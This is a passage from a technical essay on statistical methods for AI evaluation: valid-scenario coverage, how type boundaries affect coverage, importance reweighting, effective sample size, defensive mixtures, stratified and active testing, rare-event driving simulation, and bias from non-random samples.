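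The guarantee also holds only if the model fails every time the pair occurs. If the model fails on a pair 30% of the time, a single scenario with that pair has a 30% chance of showing the failure. A single failure does not identify which pair caused it, since each scenario in the table contains three pairs. Pairwise coverage also does not measure how often a failure would occur in practice.

### Only valid scenarios count

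All these counts rely on the assumption that the test contains what the tester thinks it contains. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu et al., 2026) examines this assumption for simulators that generate traffic to test self-driving cars. It distinguishes the conditions a tester requested, the conditions that occurred in the simulation, and the valid part of those that occurred, which excludes impossible events, simulator faults and duplicates. Only the valid part counts as coverage. If the tester asks for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night and the simulator produces cars in daylight, the requested scenario remains uncovered.

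In one experiment, 304 of the 360 requested simulated drives ran in full and the other 56 ran only in part. Longer drives were more likely to be incomplete. With one driving system, 84 of 90 five-second drives ran in full, but only 58 of 90 planned 7.5-second drives did. A tester who counted requested drives instead of completed ones would therefore overestimate coverage most for the longer scenarios.

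In another experiment, Cui and colleagues used 1,219 dangerous-looking events from a traffic simulator. They classed 690 as artifacts, meaning that the simulation itself had caused the danger. When they chose 100 events to cover as many categories as possible, 58 were artifacts or otherwise invalid and only 17 were valid failures of the driving system. Their own selection rule gave 99 valid failures and no artifacts, with only slightly lower coverage. The absence of artifacts is unsurprising because the rule penalises events with a high artifact score, but the experiment still shows that invalid events can raise a test's measured coverage without providing evidence about the driving system.

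A language model asked for a story in which Anna doesn't see the move may write one in which she sees it through a window. That story counts toward a different cell, and any story with a wrong answer key should be left out entirely.

Faulty scenarios also distort the statistical estimates. Each garbled story tends to be unlike any other, so it looks like a rare type. If 50 of the 1,000 natural draws in the running example were garbled, the Good–Turing estimate would rise from 42% to 44%. Chao's estimate would rise more sharply, from about 2,100 types to about 2,600, because it squares the number of types seen once.

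Deciding what counts as valid can be difficult. When Cui and colleagues checked the labels of 141 events, the two sets of labels agreed on only 41% (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.281). The two sets matched perfectly on which events were artifacts. Most disagreements were about whether one failure was a duplicate of another, which depends on how similar two events must be to count as the same type.

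### Where one type ends and another begins

No fact determines whether Anna's keys on a hook and Anna's keys in a bowl are one type of scenario or two. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that general safety guidance for automated vehicles requires good coverage but leaves the boundaries between categories to more specific standards or to expert judgement. In their example, the boundary for speed is 50, so driving at 51 counts as the same condition as driving at 120 but a different one from driving at 49.

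In the running example, the tester could merge each group of ten neighbouring ranks into one type, or split every type into ten equally common ones. The table shows the average results of the same 1,000 natural draws in each case.

| | Merged: 1,000 types | Original: 10,000 types | Split: 100,000 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types reached | 281 | 512 | 742 |
| Type coverage | 28% | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| Missing mass | 18% | 41% | 64% |
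| Chao's lower bound | 650 | 2,200 | 4,800 |
| Mass the model has mastered | 76% | 76% | 76% |

The scenarios and the model's answers are identical in all three columns, but only the last row of the table stays the same. A tester can therefore report high coverage by using broad types, or make a rival's test look inadequate by using narrow ones. The Good–Turing estimate is accurate each time, but it measures coverage of a different set of types. Volume coverage also depends on how the tester divides the space if the tester counts cells, and it depends on the choice of scale even if the tester doesn't, as in the example of the wooden cubes.

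A division of scenarios into types is more useful if a model usually gets either all the scenarios of a type right or all of them wrong, because the tester can then infer from one scenario how the model will do on the others. The tester can check this by drawing two scenarios from each of a few hundred types. A model that is right 76% of the time would get two unrelated scenarios both right or both wrong about 64% of the time. If the results for pairs from the same type match hardly more often than that, the types are too broad. If they nearly always match, and the results for pairs from neighbouring types do too, the tester can merge those neighbours. The best division may differ between models, so a test that compares several models should fix its types before anyone sees the results, and also report coverage for a coarser and a finer division.

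## Reweighting one sample to estimate several scores

A tester may want a natural score, a uniform score and a stakes-weighted score for the same model, and drawing a separate sample for each would triple the amount of testing. The tester can estimate all three from one sample if they know how likely each scenario was to be drawn. They keep the model's answers and change only how much each one counts.

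### Importance weights

Suppose delicately balanced stacks make up 5% of the stacks in real kitchens, but a tester makes them half of a 1,000-item test in order to study them. A model that judges 55% of delicate stacks and 98% of the others correctly gets 275 and 490 right, so its raw score is 76.5%. To recover the score for real kitchens, the tester gives each scenario an *importance weight*, its probability under the target divided by its probability under the sampling distribution:

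$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

Delicate stacks get a weight of 5%/50% = 0.1 and the others get 95%/50% = 1.9. The estimate is the total weight of the correct answers divided by the total weight of all answers:

$$\frac{275 \times 0.1 + 490 \times 1.9}{500 \times 0.1 + 500 \times 1.9} \approx 95.9\%.$$

Reweighting works because a scenario $x$ drawn with probability $q(x)$ and given weight $p(x)/q(x)$ contributes $p(x)$ on average, as it would in a sample from the target distribution $p$. For a stakes-weighted score, the tester also multiplies each weight by the severity of a mistake in that scenario.

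The method requires the tester to know both probabilities for every scenario drawn, at least up to a constant factor, which cancels in the division. Every scenario that can occur under the target must also have some chance of being drawn. *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) gives this second requirement as the condition for the weighted average to approach the true value as the sample grows. If a generator never produces a wet shelf, the average covers only kitchens with dry shelves, whatever the weights.

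A tester who knows the exact probabilities can detect such an omission by averaging the weights, which should come to about 1. In the constructed world of 10,000 situation types, a sample drawn evenly from the 100 most common types has an average weight of about 0.53, because the other types, which make up 47% of occurrences, can't appear in it.

### Effective sample size

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted answers can dominate it. Suppose each answer varies with the same variance $\sigma^2$, whatever its weight. The weighted average of $n$ answers then has variance $\sigma^2 \sum w_i^2 / (\sum w_i)^2$, while a plain average of $m$ direct draws has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the *effective sample size*:

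$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{n}{1 + \operatorname{Var}(w)},$$

where the approximation holds for weights that average 1. On the statistics blog Xi'an's Og, Xi'an (2010), in *Effective sample size*, likewise derives the formula from the variance of the weights. For the kitchen stacks, the squared weights add up to 1,810, so the 1,000 scenarios are worth about 552 drawn at natural frequencies.

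In the constructed world, reweighting works much better in one direction than in the other. A thousand uniform draws are worth only about 6 natural draws for the natural score:

$$\frac{1{,}000}{\sum_i p_i^2 \big/ \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}} = \frac{1{,}000}{171.7} \approx 5.8.$$

A thousand natural draws are worth about 204 uniform draws for the uniform score:

$$\frac{1{,}000}{\sum_i \left(\tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^2 \big/ p_i} = \frac{1{,}000}{4.89} \approx 204.$$

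The cup on the table accounts for 10.2% of natural occurrences but only 0.01% of uniform draws, so its weight is 1,022 when a uniform sample is used to estimate the natural score. About nine uniform samples in ten don't contain it. In the others, a single answer about a cup typically accounts for more than half of the total weight. When a natural sample is used to estimate the uniform score, no weight exceeds 9.8, because natural sampling draws even the rarest type about a tenth as often as uniform sampling does.

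With continuous parameters the difference can be more extreme. If a tester draws wooden cubes evenly by side length, up to 10 cm, and reweights them to be even by volume, no weight exceeds 3, and 1,000 cubes are about as informative as 556 drawn evenly by volume. If the tester draws them evenly by volume and reweights them to be even by side length, the weights have no upper limit. Cubes under 1 mm make up 1% of the target but only one in a million of the draws, and each has a weight above 3,000. The variance of the estimate is infinite. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, warns that this method, known generally as importance sampling, can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance.

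### Mixing the distributions

A tester who wants both scores can draw half of the scenarios from each distribution. The sampling probability of type $i$ is then $q_i = \tfrac12 p_i + \tfrac12 u_i$, where $u_i$ is its uniform probability. Since $q_i$ is at least half of $p_i$ and at least half of $u_i$, no weight can exceed 2 for either score. The average squared weight can't exceed 2 either, because

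$$\sum_i q_i w_i^2 = \sum_i p_i w_i \le 2,$$

so 1,000 draws are worth at least 500 for each score. In the constructed world they are worth about 660 for each. Two separate samples of 500 would cost the same and be worth only 500 each. The weight depends on the mixed probability, whichever half a scenario came from, so a cup from the natural half counts the same as a cup from the uniform half.

| 1,000 draws | Worth for the natural score | Worth for the uniform score | Largest weight, natural | Largest weight, uniform |
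|---|---|---|---|---|
| All uniform | 6 | 1,000 | 1,022 | 1 |
| 90% uniform, 10% natural | 185 | 948 | 9.9 | 1.1 |
| Half and half | 660 | 660 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 10% uniform, 90% natural | 973 | 309 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| All natural | 1,000 | 204 | 1 | 9.8 |

Replacing 100 of 1,000 uniform draws with natural ones raises the effective sample size for the natural score from 6 to 185 and lowers it for the uniform score by about 5%. Hesterberg calls this a *defensive mixture*. If a share $\lambda$ of the draws comes from the target distribution, no weight exceeds $1/\lambda$, and for large samples the variance is at most $1/\lambda$ times that of direct sampling. He generally uses a share between 0.1 and 0.5.

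Hesterberg uses a standard bell curve to show the danger of leaving out the target. The tester wants to estimate the probability of a value above 2.326, which is 1%. Drawing from a bell curve centred on 2.326 divides the variance of this estimate by 37, but using the same draws to estimate the mean of the original curve multiplies the variance of that estimate by 1,433. Both figures are for weights that have not been rescaled to add up to 1. In his simulations, an equal mixture of the two curves with rescaled weights cut the mean squared error of the small probability estimate about fifteenfold and raised that of the mean estimate by only about 28%.

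The same method works for more than two scores. The 100 high-stakes types come up only about six times in 1,000 half-and-half draws, too few for a separate score. A tester can instead draw a third of the scenarios at natural frequencies, a third uniformly over all types and a third uniformly over the high-stakes types. No weight then exceeds 3, and the 1,000 draws estimate each score about as precisely as 440 draws made directly for the natural score, 445 for the uniform score and 337 for the high-stakes score.

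### A guide to the error, not a measure of it

The formula for effective sample size uses only the weights, but the actual error also depends on which scenarios the model gets wrong. The table compares two models in the constructed world. One is right on the 1,000 most common types and wrong on all others, and the other is right 67% of the time on every type. The figures come from the usual large-sample formula, which is only a rough approximation for uniform draws reweighted to estimate the natural score.

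| Standard error in percentage points, 1,000 draws | Right on the 1,000 commonest types: natural score | The same model: uniform score | Right 67% of the time on every type: natural score | The same model: uniform score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All uniform | 9.8 | 0.9 | 19.5 | 1.5 |
| All natural | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Half and half | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The effective sample size predicts the error exactly for the model that is equally accurate everywhere, but greatly overstates it for the other model. A thousand natural draws have an effective sample size of 204 for the uniform score, yet they estimate that score about as precisely as 1,000 uniform draws. This is because the heavily weighted answers are about rare types, on which this model always fails, so it hardly matters which rare types the sample contains. Testers should therefore calculate the standard error from the weighted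 answers as well as reporting the effective sample size.

The effective sample size calculated from a sample can also be too high. About 37% of samples of 1,000 uniform draws miss all ten of the most common types, which make up 30% of natural occurrences. In those samples, the remaining weights are more even, so the formula typically gives about 50 instead of 6. The average weight is a better warning because it drops to about 0.7.

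How precise an estimate needs to be depends on the decision. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) replayed published results from benchmarks of AI agents to see how many tasks would have been enough to reach the full benchmark's conclusion about which of two agents was better. It allowed a wrong conclusion in at most 5% of cases and no conclusion in at most 25%. By that standard, 15% of the tasks were enough for AppWorld, which tests agents on tasks in everyday apps, but SWE-bench Verified, which tests them on software repair, needed 90%. A weighted sample that estimates each model's score well may still be too small to rank two similar models.

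### Strata and Neyman's allocation

In *stratified sampling*, the tester divides the scenarios into groups, or strata, and decides how many to draw from each. If stratum $h$ has share $W_h$ of the target and the tester draws $n_h$ scenarios from it, the variance of the weighted score is

$$\sum_h \frac{W_h^2\, \sigma_h^2}{n_h}, \qquad \sigma_h = \sqrt{a_h(1-a_h)},$$

where $a_h$ is the model's accuracy in that stratum. For a fixed total, the variance is lowest when $n_h$ is proportional to $W_h \sigma_h$, a rule named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. It gives more draws to strata that carry more weight and to those where the model's answers are less predictable.

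In the following example, a mistake in a rare, high-stakes scenario is 100 times as serious as a mistake in any other scenario. The tester has 1,000 draws and a rough guess at the model's accuracy.

| | Common | Rare | Rare and costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of occurrences | 90% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| Share of frequency times cost | 60% | 6% | 33% |
| Guessed accuracy | 95% | 70% | 70% |
| Draws in proportion to frequency | 900 | 95 | 5 |
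| Neyman's allocation for the natural score | 811 | 180 | 9 |
| Neyman's allocation for the stakes-weighted score | 418 | 93 | 489 |

Neyman's allocation hardly improves the estimate of the natural score, whose standard error is 0.8 percentage points whether scenarios are drawn in proportion to frequency or by the allocation for that score. The choice matters much more for the stakes-weighted score. Its standard error is 6.9 points with draws in proportion to frequency, 5.1 with the allocation for the natural score, and 1.0 with the allocation for the stakes-weighted score. With that last allocation, the natural score has a standard error of 1.1 points. A tester who wants both scores should therefore design the sample for the stakes-weighted one, which raises the natural score's standard error by only 0.3 points.

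The guessed accuracies affect only the design's efficiency, so a bad guess doesn't bias the score. But if the model gets 20 out of 20 scenarios right in a small pilot study of one stratum, the estimated $\sigma_h$ is zero, and the rule assigns no further draws to that stratum, even though the model may still fail there one time in ten. Setting a minimum number of draws for every stratum prevents this.

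### Active testing

A tester can also use the answers so far to choose the next scenario. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) developed a method for this when inputs are plentiful but correct answers take a lot of work to obtain. Diary entries and video clips are such cases, because someone has to work out the right answers.

The tester starts with a pool of $N$ scenarios and enough money to label $M$ of them. A second model, the *surrogate*, predicts how likely the tested model is to be wrong on each scenario. The tester draws the next scenario at random, with a higher probability where the expected error is larger, then finds the correct answer and, if the budget allows, retrains the surrogate. Because no scenario is drawn twice, the weights are slightly more complicated than $p/q$. For the scenario drawn at step $m$, let $r_m$ be the chance it would have had if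 all the remaining scenarios were equally likely, divided by the chance it actually had. Its weight is

$$1 + (r_m - 1)\,\frac{N-M}{N-m}.$$

If the remaining scenarios were equally likely to be drawn, $r_m$ and the weight both equal 1. Kossen and colleagues also give every scenario a minimum probability, which bounds the weights even when the surrogate is badly wrong. Without the weights, their estimates clearly overstated the error, because the method draws difficult items more often.

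Suppose the surrogate accurately predicts that a model will fail on half of 100 scenarios and on 2% of the other 900. The true error rate over the pool is 6.8%. If the tester draws in proportion to expected error, about 74% of the first draws come from the difficult 100, and the unweighted error rate is about 37%. Weighting the results brings the estimate back to 6.8% on average. In this example, however, the estimate varies as much as one from random draws, because an occasional failure on an easy scenario has a weight of 3.4. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) recommends using the root mean square of the error instead of its average. For right-or-wrong answers, this is the square root of the failure probability. Drawing in proportion to it takes about 36% of the draws from the difficult scenarios and reduces the variance by a factor of about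 1.8.

In image-classification experiments by Kossen and colleagues, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on the simpler datasets and about half as many on a harder one. When they used the tested network's own uncertainty as the surrogate, active testing sometimes did worse than random sampling, because an overconfident network's uncertainty doesn't reveal its most serious mistakes. A different kind of surrogate, or an average of several networks, usually worked better.

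Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the method's computation enough to make it practical for language models. They found that the surrogate can be smaller than the tested model, can learn from a few examples in its prompt instead of being trained, and doesn't need updating during the test. A tester can choose good scenarios without first running the tested model on the whole pool.

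Ashouritaklimi and colleagues add a correction based on cheap predictions. A proxy model guesses the answer to every scenario in the pool, which gives a predicted error $\tilde\ell_i$ for each one and an average $\tilde R$ over the pool. The tester then replaces each observed error $\ell_i$ with

$$\ell_i - \lambda\,(\tilde\ell_i - \tilde R)$$

before applying the weights. The subtracted part averages zero over the pool, so for any fixed $\lambda$ the estimate remains unbiased even if the proxy is poor. With the best $\lambda$, the variance falls by the factor $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the original estimate and the correction. A correlation of 0.7 roughly halves the number of labels needed. With a poor proxy and a large $\lambda$, however, the variance increases. They tested the method on tables of data and on images, so its value for everyday scenarios remains to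 be seen.

### Accidents in simulated traffic

Reweighting is probably most developed in driving simulation. Serious accidents are so rare that ordinary driving yields little information about them, a problem researchers call the *curse of rarity*. To estimate a probability $p$ with a relative error of $\epsilon$, a tester needs about $1/(p\,\epsilon^2)$ ordinary simulations. If 12 drives in a million are dangerous, estimating that rate to within 10% takes about eight million simulations.

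O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, simulated a car with five others around it on a two-kilometre stretch of highway in California. They called a drive dangerous if the time left before a collision fell below a threshold. A search program repeatedly adjusted the distribution of starting positions, speeds and other drivers' behaviour to make danger more frequent. The researchers then fixed that distribution, drew a new sample from it and weighted each drive to correct for the difference from ordinary traffic. In the riskier distribution, the other cars tended to box the tested car in, and those behind it drove 20% faster.

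The new distribution produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous drives as ordinary simulation, with the largest gain for the rarest events. At the strictest threshold, 1.3 million ordinary simulations gave a rate of 12.4 dangerous drives per million, with a standard error of 3.1. With 100,000 drives each, the weighted estimate was 19.8 with a standard error of 8.9, and the ordinary estimate was 20 with a standard error of 14.1. Ordinary simulation would therefore need about two and a half times as many drives to match the weighted estimate's precision. At the loosest threshold, where about 1,860 drives per million were dangerous, weighting did not improve precision.

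These comparisons leave out the search, which took 500,000 simulations for this driving system. At one threshold, the weighted estimate was also 1,080 per million, about two and a half standard errors below the 1,330 from the 1.3 million ordinary drives. This could be chance, but weighted estimates tend to come out too low when the sample happens to miss a few accidents that would have carried heavy weight.

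To calculate the weights, O'Kelly and colleagues had to know how likely each situation is in ordinary traffic. They trained models of human drivers on videos of the same highway, from a public dataset collected by the US Department of Transportation. For the cars' starting positions, angles and speeds, they assumed plausible distributions. They acknowledge that modelling ordinary traffic is a difficult statistical task, and that the accident rate is meaningful only if the model is accurate. No comparable dataset exists for kitchens or shared flats.

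### Samples without known probabilities

O'Kelly and colleagues could reweight the results of a search because the search produced a distribution with a known formula. ExploreToM instead keeps individual stories, whose probabilities are unknown. The same is true of scenarios that experts pick by hand. To use a search like ExploreToM's for estimation, a tester could follow O'Kelly and colleagues' procedure for driving by noting which plots caused the most failures, giving those plots a higher probability in the generator, and drawing a new sample.

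In a *probability sample*, every scenario has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) argue in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* that evaluations of AI systems should start with a probability sample. They study *disaggregated* evaluation, which reports a separate score for each kind of task or conversation. They note that in deployed systems, a conversation often reaches a human grader because somebody complained or a filter flagged it, so its chance of selection is unknown.

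Kawano and colleagues demonstrate the danger of treating a non-random sample as random with PRISM, a dataset of conversations between people and language models. At each turn, people saw several responses, rated each from 1 to 100, and chose one to continue with. The chosen responses averaged 81.7 and the rejected ones 54.1. Kawano and colleagues drew samples in which rejected responses were about twice as likely to be included as chosen ones, then calculated averages as if the samples were random. Across 63 groups of conversations and 100 repetitions, the averages were too low. Larger samples narrowed the confidence intervals without reducing the bias, so the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

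The selection looked harmless by one common measure, since the correlation between a response's rating and whether it was sampled was only about 0.03. But an unweighted average over a share $f$ of a population has an error of exactly

$$\rho \,\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\;\sigma,$$

where $\rho$ is that correlation in the sample and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the ratings. With $f = 5\%$ and $\rho = 0.029$, the error is about an eighth of a standard deviation, which is typical of a random sample of only 63 ratings. The selected sample contained about 3,400.

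If testers know how the selection worked, they can remove the bias by giving each chosen response about 1.85 times the weight of a rejected one. They can't work out that number from the sampled ratings alone. Ratings predicted by a language model don't solve the problem either. In PRISM, people rated chosen responses about 28 points higher than rejected ones, but a language model used as a judge scored them only about 5 points higher, so its scores left out most of the difference that caused the bias.

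The experiment concerns people's satisfaction, but a test of everyday understanding could have the same bias. If users report a model's mistakes about physics more readily than its successes, a test built from their reports will understate the model's accuracy, however many reports there are.

Some methods choose the subset of a benchmark's questions that best predicted the full scores of earlier models. Kawano and colleagues cite research in which no such method consistently beat a random subset when the tested model was more accurate than the models used to choose the questions.

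Reweighting requires known probabilities, and many generated tests provide only some of them. For example, a tester can reweight BigToM's 25 conditions to match how often false beliefs occur, but can't correct for too many baristas in the details GPT-4 supplied.

### Ranges for unknown frequencies

When nobody knows how often situations occur, a tester can calculate the score for every plausible set of frequencies and report the range. Suppose model A is right on 98% of ordinary scenes and 60% of scenes with a false belief, while model B is right on 96% and 90%. If false beliefs make up a share $s$ of all scenes, the natural scores are

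$$S_A = 0.98 - 0.38\,s, \qquad S_B = 0.96 - 0.06\,s.$$

If $s$ is between 1% and 10%, model A scores between 94.2% and 97.6%, and model B between 95.4% and 95.9%. The models tie at $s = 6.25\%$, so which one scores higher depends on whether false beliefs are more or less common than that. The tie point is often more useful than the two ranges, because a reader may be confident that the true share is below it without knowing exactly what it is.

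In the constructed world, the model that is right on the 1,000 most common types scores between 57% and 90%, depending on how steeply the frequencies fall. The tester can estimate its score under each possible distribution by reweighting the same sample. The half-and-half sample of 1,000 draws has an effective sample size of about 850 for the flattest distribution ($s = 0.8$) and about 400 for the steepest ($s = 1.2$).

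If the tester has a rough estimate of every frequency but doesn't trust it, another approach is to assume that each scenario may be up to $\Gamma$ times as common or as rare as estimated. The score is lowest when every failure is $\Gamma$ times as common and every success $\Gamma$ times as rare. If the estimated score is $S$, the limits are

$$\frac{S}{S + \Gamma^2(1-S)} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\Gamma^2 S}{\Gamma^2 S + (1-S)}.$$

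For a score of 90% and $\Gamma = 2$, the range is 69% to 97%. This is a worst case, since errors in the estimated frequencies are unlikely to be perfectly correlated with the model's failures. The range covers only uncertainty about frequencies, so sampling error would widen it.

A small natural sample can narrow the range considerably, even if the tester doesn't run the models on it. If six of 300 recorded everyday scenes involve a false belief, the 95% confidence interval for $s$ is about 0.7% to 4.3%. Model A's score then lies between 96.4% and 97.7%. The whole interval for $s$ is below 6.25%, so if the accuracies are right, model A is ahead for the population the scenes represent.
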